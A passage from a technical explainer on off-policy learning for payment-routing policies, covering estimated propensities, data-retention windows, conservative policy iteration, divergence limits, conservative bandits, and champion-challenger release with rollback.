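A company can estimate missing propensities from the log, and sometimes should do so even when it knows the true ones. *Efficient Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback* (Narita, Yasui and Yata, 2019) proves that in large samples, estimated propensities give the lowest possible variance and true ones give a higher variance. The example with 230 attempts shows why. The true propensity is 0.02, but the policy took the action on 2.3% of payments. Using 0.023 instead gives 207/(0.023 × 10,000), or exactly 90%. The proof requires every action to have a positive probability in every context, and the log must contain everything that influenced the choice of action.

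Large systems often break these conditions. At Meta, auctions, caching and business rules applied after the ranking model can change which ad appears. Malmir and colleagues therefore train a classifier to predict which policy an ad impression came from. If the classifier gives a 60% chance to a new policy and a 20% chance to the logged one, the impression gets a weight of 3. They clip these weights and use them to train a reward model that is accurate for the ads the new policies would show.

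On Meta's live traffic, this weighted model picked the better policies more reliably than an unweighted one. Adding a doubly robust correction made it the most accurate method for identifying the best policy. For impressions unlike anything in the log, Malmir and colleagues recommend an A/B test instead of a larger weight. In *Balanced Off-Policy Evaluation for Personalized Pricing*, Elmachtoub, Gupta and Zhao also warn that IPS and doubly robust methods can perform badly when the old policy explored little or not at all.

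### Safe off-policy learning

Some recent methods aim to guarantee that a newly trained policy is no worse than the one in production. *Safe Deployment for Counterfactual Learning to Rank with Exposure-Based Risk Minimization* (Gupta, Oosterhuis and de Rijke, 2023) adapts CRM to search rankings, where the number of possible orderings makes ordinary propensities extremely small. Instead of these propensities, the method uses the probability that users look at each document, and it penalizes a new ranking policy for changing this too much. The penalty shrinks as the log grows. In the paper's experiments, the method avoided the poor performance of plain IPS when data was limited and still did well when data was plentiful.

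That guarantee depends on a model of how users examine search results. *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (Gupta, 2025) adds a method that stays safe even if users don't behave as the model predicts.

Guarantees based on confidence bounds hold only with high probability for each new policy, so frequent retraining raises the chance that at least one will fail. If each weekly retraining had an independent 5% chance of producing a worse policy, the chance of this happening at least once in a year would be 93%. The guarantees also cover only the new policy's performance, not that of the model that follows it. SquareCB would have passed such a test at Adyen, even though the model that followed was weaker.

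## Longer data windows and limits on policy change

A company can damp the feedback loop without exploring more. It can keep old records for longer, or limit how far each new policy moves from the last one. It can also test a new policy on a small share of traffic before giving it the rest.

### How long to keep old records

A longer window holds more records of rarely used actions, but the older ones may describe a bank that has since changed. Suppose an action succeeds on about 84% of payments at one bank, and the log gains 50 records of it a week. The bank's success rate for this action rises by half a percentage point a week, and the company predicts next week's rate from the average over the window. All errors in the table are in percentage points:

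| Window | Standard error | Bias from old records | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 5.2 | 0.5 | 5.2 |
| 2 weeks | 3.7 | 0.75 | 3.7 |
| 4 weeks | 2.6 | 1.25 | 2.9 |
| 6 weeks | 2.1 | 1.75 | 2.7 |
| 13 weeks | 1.4 | 3.5 | 3.8 |

A six-week window is best for this action. With 5,000 records a week, a one-week window would be best, because the standard error would start at only 0.5 points. A company that uses the same window for every action, as Adyen does with its 30 days, therefore probably keeps too much data on common actions and too little on rare ones. As a policy narrows, the best window for a neglected action lengthens slowly, roughly doubling when the action's weekly records fall by a factor of eight.

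Sudden changes favour short windows more strongly. Suppose a bank changes its rules, and the success rate of the policy's preferred action falls from 93% to 85% while the alternative's stays at 90%. With weekly retraining and steady traffic, a four-week window shows that the alternative is better after two weeks, and a 13-week window shows it after five weeks. During the extra three weeks, five more payments in every 100 fail at that bank.

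Old records can also become misleading when people react to the policy. In an example from Kehrenberg and colleagues, borrowers change their payment patterns because of a lender's model. The problem is probably worse with fraud, since thieves have a strong reason to abandon a method once a company starts blocking it.

### Storing old failures

A company that has too few failures in its data can keep old ones after their window has passed. But keeping failures without the successes from the same log biases the estimated success rate, which choosing actions does not do. The worst action on the example payment succeeds 84% of the time. Over a million payments, SquareCB at $\gamma$ = 10,000 produces about 840 successes and 160 failures for this action. If the company adds the 2,400 failures from an old epsilon-greedy log and leaves out the 12,600 successes, the action appears to succeed 25% of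 the time.

Keeping every old attempt with the action would fix this. To save space, the company could keep all the failures and a random tenth of the successes, then count each kept success ten times. That takes 3,660 records instead of 15,000, and the estimated success rate stays at 84% on average.

The age of the records can still distort the comparison between actions. If a bank's results improve by half a point a week whichever action is taken, and the weak action's records are six weeks older on average, that action looks three points worse than it is. Adding the date as a feature can help the model separate the effect of time from the effect of the action, but only if both actions have records from some of the same weeks.

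Another option is to give records less weight as they age. If each generation of data counts half as much as the next newer one, the effective sample size and average age are the same as for a window of three equal generations. In the toy model of forgetting, the loop also stays stable up to the same strength of feedback. The two methods differ mainly after a sudden change. With halving, new data get half the weight after one generation, compared with a third in the window. After three generations, old data still have an eighth of the weight, while the window no longer includes them.

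### Retraining on several earlier deployments

The closest thing to a test of Adyen's short window is a simulation in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024). It used public credit data with 11 features per applicant. The higher an applicant's predicted risk of default, the more likely the simulation was to redraw some of their features at random. The researchers retrained a model on data from only the latest deployment, the last two, the last four, the most recent half, or all of them.

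Each model's loss changed once applicants had reacted to the model. Retraining on data from two deployments instead of one cut this change nearly in half, especially in the early rounds, and the benefit remained after 50 rounds. Longer windows reduced the change further, but each extension helped less, and half the history worked almost as well as all of it. Memory and time per retraining grew in proportion to the length of the window.

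In this simulation the applicants reacted only to the latest model and nothing else changed, so old data was less likely to go out of date than it would be at a bank. The measure also covers only the stability of the decisions, not their quality. A longer window leads to the same set of stable points as a short one, so a lender with a bad stable point can't solve that problem just by using a longer window.

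Khorsandi and colleagues also prove that older data can make some divergent loops converge. Under one set of assumptions, retraining on the latest data is guaranteed to converge only if a ratio similar to Perdomo and colleagues' is below 1. Under a slightly stronger assumption, averaging the last two deployments raises this limit to about 1.155. Longer averages have not yet given a better guarantee.

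A longer window can also slow convergence. In Hardt's recursion with positive feedback of $\beta = 0.9$, removing 99% of the initial error takes 44 retrainings on the latest data, but 66 on the average of the last two generations. The simulated applicants probably produced mostly negative feedback, because those with risky-looking features were the most likely to change them.

A longer data window may not help at all if the policy uses a hard cutoff. In the earlier hospital example, the alarm alternated between on and off when each model was trained on one generation of data. With a window of three generations, it stays on for two generations and off for two, and the average death rate is still 30%.

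### Mixing the old policy with the new

Instead of changing the data, a company can change the policy more gradually. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, introduced *conservative policy iteration*, which gives the new policy only a share $s$ of the decisions:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid x) = (1-s)\,\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid x) + s\,\pi'(a\mid x)$$

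Here $\pi'$ is the policy that looks best after retraining. Ordinary retraining corresponds to $s = 1$.

The method is for planning problems, in which an action affects later situations. Let $A$ be the average advantage of the new policy's choices over the old policy's, measured in the situations that the old policy encounters. The difficulty is that the new policy will encounter different situations, where its choices may be worse. Let $m$ be the largest average gain or loss from its choices in any single situation, and let a reward one step later count $d$ times as much. Kakade and Langford prove that the value of the policy rises by at least

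$$\frac{s}{1-d}\left(A - \frac{2\,s\,d\,m}{1-d(1-s)}\right)$$

The gain is proportional to $s$, while for small $s$ the possible damage grows with $s^2$, so a small enough step is safe whenever $A$ is positive. If rewards range from 0 to $R$, a step of $s = (1-d)A/4R$ guarantees an improvement of at least $A^2/8R$. With $d = 0.9$, $R = 1$ and $A = 0.1$, this step changes 0.25% of decisions and guarantees a gain of at least 0.00125. Getting from the lowest possible value to the highest would take up to 800 such steps.

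For card payments, the bound gives no reason to change the policy slowly. One payment doesn't determine the next, so $d = 0$ and the second term disappears. If the new policy is better, the company gains most by switching completely. Smaller steps are still useful because they keep the old policy's choices in the log.

### When mixing stops a cycle

Suppose action A succeeds 90% of the time at some bank and action B 60%, and the company trains only on data from the latest generation. The model correctly predicts 90% for A even without local records. If the log contains no attempts with B at this bank, the model extrapolates from other banks and predicts 95% for B. A policy that always uses A is therefore followed by one that always uses B. The next log contains B's failures, so the policy after that returns to A. The success rate alternates between 90% and 60%.

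If the new policy makes only 10% of the decisions, the first mixed policy uses B on 10% of payments and succeeds 87% of the time. If the bank handles 1,000 payments per generation, the log has about 100 attempts with B, of which about 40 fail, so the next model correctly ranks A above B. B's share then falls to 9%, 8.1%, and so on, and with unlimited data the cycle would be over.

With 1,000 payments per generation, B's share typically becomes so small after about 30 generations that a generation records no failures of B. The model then recommends B again, and B's share jumps by ten percentage points. Mixing still reduces the average loss from 15 successes per 100 payments to about one, and permanently assigning a small share of payments at random would prevent the jump.

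Mixing works less well when the model is too simple. In Young and Sutton's example, going left gives a reward of 0 and going right gives 2, but the model underestimates the reward for whichever path the policy takes more often. With the same 10% steps, the share of decisions going right ends up alternating between 47% and 53%, and the average reward between 0.95 and 1.05. The policy therefore gets about half the reward it could, which the small size of the oscillation could hide on a chart. The guarantee doesn't apply because it requires the new policy's true advantage to be positive, and it is negative at every second update.

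In *Ensuring Monotonic Policy Improvement in Entropy-regularized Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu and Matsubara (2020) choose the size of each update from the estimated advantage, and can reject the update if the estimate is negative. They tested this method in a maze and on a simulated pendulum. The method wouldn't help in the Young and Sutton example if the estimate came from the same faulty model.

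*Deep Conservative Policy Iteration* (Vieillard, Pietquin and Geist, 2019) reports that researchers had rarely implemented the original method in the 17 years since its publication, and never with neural networks.

Small steps can also slow a loop that would have settled by itself. With $\beta = 0.9$ in Hardt's recursion, moving only halfway to each retrained model raises the number of retrainings from 44 to 90. Khorsandi and colleagues studied a related penalty on changes to a model's parameters, and the convergence rates they proved were no better with it than without it. Engineers should therefore check whether a loop's feedback is negative before damping it.

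### Limits on divergence

Mixtures are awkward with large models because the company has to keep every old policy that still has a share. In *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) extended the guarantee to any new policy that stays close to the old one. They measured closeness by *total variation*, which for one situation is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two policies' action probabilities. For example, moving from a 90:10 split to 80:20 is a distance of 0.1. In their bound, the possible damage grows with the square of the largest such distance in any situation.

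Applied exactly, the bound allows only very small steps. Schulman and colleagues therefore replaced it with a fixed limit on the average *KL divergence*, another measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. This gave up the strict guarantee, but the policy still tended to improve steadily in simulated robot control and Atari games. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) starts its analysis of reinforcement learning for language models from the same kind of bound. It also gives a conversion between the two measures, under which a KL divergence of 0.02 means a total variation of at most 0.1.

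As with mixing, the bound imposes no constraint in a bandit problem, where $d = 0$. Methods such as CRM keep the new policy close to the old one because estimates for very different policies are unreliable. Gupta reports that a search-ranking policy trained with a penalty for moving away from the old policy needed 89% to 97% fewer user interactions to match the production system than one trained with plain IPS.

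*Practical and Robust Safety Guarantees for Advanced Counterfactual Learning to Rank* (2024) points out that these methods assume the old policy is safe. If the old policy is bad, limiting policy change slows the recovery. Removing 90% of a bad policy takes 22 generations if each generation replaces 10% of the previous policy.

A limit on each step also doesn't limit the total change. Suppose a policy uses a weak action on 2% of payments and each new generation halves that share. The first halving changes the policy by a KL divergence of only 0.004, and each later one by less. After seven generations, the policy tries the action on only one payment in 6,400.

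### A floor under performance

Another approach lets the policy change freely as long as its overall results stay close to those of a trusted *baseline*, usually the policy already in production. *Conservative Contextual Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2025) combines this idea with SquareCB. It uses costs instead of rewards, so a failed payment would have a cost of 1 and a successful one a cost of 0. At every point in time, the algorithm's total expected cost must be at most $1+\tau$ times what the baseline's would have been. If the baseline fails on 10% of payments and $\tau$ is 1%, the algorithm may cause one extra failure per 1,000 payments.

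Each decision goes like this:

1. SquareCB draws an action in the usual way.
2. The algorithm adds up the predicted costs of its own past choices, the known costs of the baseline's choices and the predicted cost of the new action.
3. It adds a safety margin for errors in the predictions.
4. If the total is within the limit, it takes the action and trains on the result. Otherwise it takes the baseline's action.

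*Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) describes turns given to the baseline as building up a budget for later exploration. Deb and colleagues prove that, with high probability, their algorithm never breaks the limit and its average regret still shrinks toward zero. The time spent on the baseline adds a term to the regret bound. If the baseline is nearly optimal, cutting the tolerance to one-tenth can make this term 100 times as large.

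The safety margin after $n$ learning decisions is $16\sqrt{n(\mathrm{Reg}_{Sq}+\log(4/\delta))}$. Even with the smallest oracle error that the theorem allows and 95% confidence, the margin is about 3,700 failures after 10,000 decisions. If the budget allows one extra failure per 1,000 payments, it takes 3.7 million payments to cover this margin, unless the algorithm's choices have beaten the baseline in the meantime. Adyen's dataset reaches that number in about 15 hours, but a small company might need years.

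In tests on six public classification datasets, the algorithm and a variant had lower regret over 5,000 decisions than an earlier method based on a linear model. They also kept to the limit, while versions without the safety check sometimes broke it. But the baseline always chose the same class, so it was probably much easier to beat than a real production policy.

The limit applies to the running total, so a bad generation can be deployed without breaking it. After 10 million payments at the baseline's success rate, the company in the example would have an unused allowance of 10,000 extra failures. A generation that succeeded 0.18 percentage points less often than the baseline could then handle another 12.5 million payments before breaking the limit. A generation that was 0.1 points worse could run indefinitely without breaking it.

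The floor also does little to improve the next model's training data. In Deb and colleagues' algorithm, the oracle doesn't train on rounds where the baseline acts, so learning stops whenever the safety check fails. An earlier algorithm in *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) does learn from those rounds, but they only add records of actions that the baseline already takes.

### Challengers, staged release and rollback

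The simplest protection is to test each new policy, the *challenger*, against the current one, the *champion*, before it gets all the traffic. A 0.2% difference takes about 436,000 payments per arm to detect, as calculated earlier. A challenger that much worse than the champion would lose about 800 successful payments during the test, but about 76,000 if it handled all of Adyen's traffic for a week. If the challenger succeeds, the company can raise its share of traffic in stages, which leaves time to notice problems that appear only at scale. The company can also keep the champion ready in case it has to switch back.

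*OpenLoopEvolve* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies such rules to AI agents that carry out long tasks. The policy here sets when the agent should plan, check its work, retry or stop. A language model proposes a new version, which has to do well against the champion under identical conditions. A released version takes over only between tasks, and the system restores the previous one if results get worse. In a simulated business lasting a year, agents with this system earned more and failed less often than agents that kept their original policy. That comparison tests the whole system, so it doesn't show how much the release rules contributed.

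Release rules keep a bad policy away from most customers, but they don't repair the data that produced it. Suppose a company replaces epsilon-greedy at 6% with SquareCB at $\gamma$ = 10,000. It handles a million payments like the earlier example each week and trains on the last four weeks:

| Weeks since the switch | Records of the worst action in the window |
|---|---|
| 0 | 60,000 |
| 1 | 46,000 |
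| 2 | 32,000 |
| 3 | 18,000 |
| 4 | 4,000 |

If the first challenger fails its test because it has too little data on weak actions, SquareCB's champion stays in place for another week. The next challenger then has even less data and will probably fail too. The company has avoided an oscillation, but it may be unable to replace its policy when the banks change.

After a rollback, the window still contains records from the bad policy, and whether to keep them depends on what went wrong. If the policy overused a weak action, its records should stay in the next model's training data because they show how poorly that action works. If it led doctors to enter wrong diagnoses, the company should correct or discard those records. Archiving the training data along with each policy would let the company rebuild a model from before the problem began.

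Always keeping the winner can also narrow the data step by step, because policies that explore less do better on a test of current performance. On the example payment, epsilon-greedy at 6% loses 0.24 successes per 100 payments to exploration. Suppose each challenger differs from the champion only in exploring half as much. After three challengers win, exploration is down to 0.75%, and the company gains 0.21 successes per 100 payments but collects only one-eighth as many records of the worst action. To prevent this, the company could require every challenger to explore at least as much as the champion, or collect random data on separate traffic that no challenger can take over.
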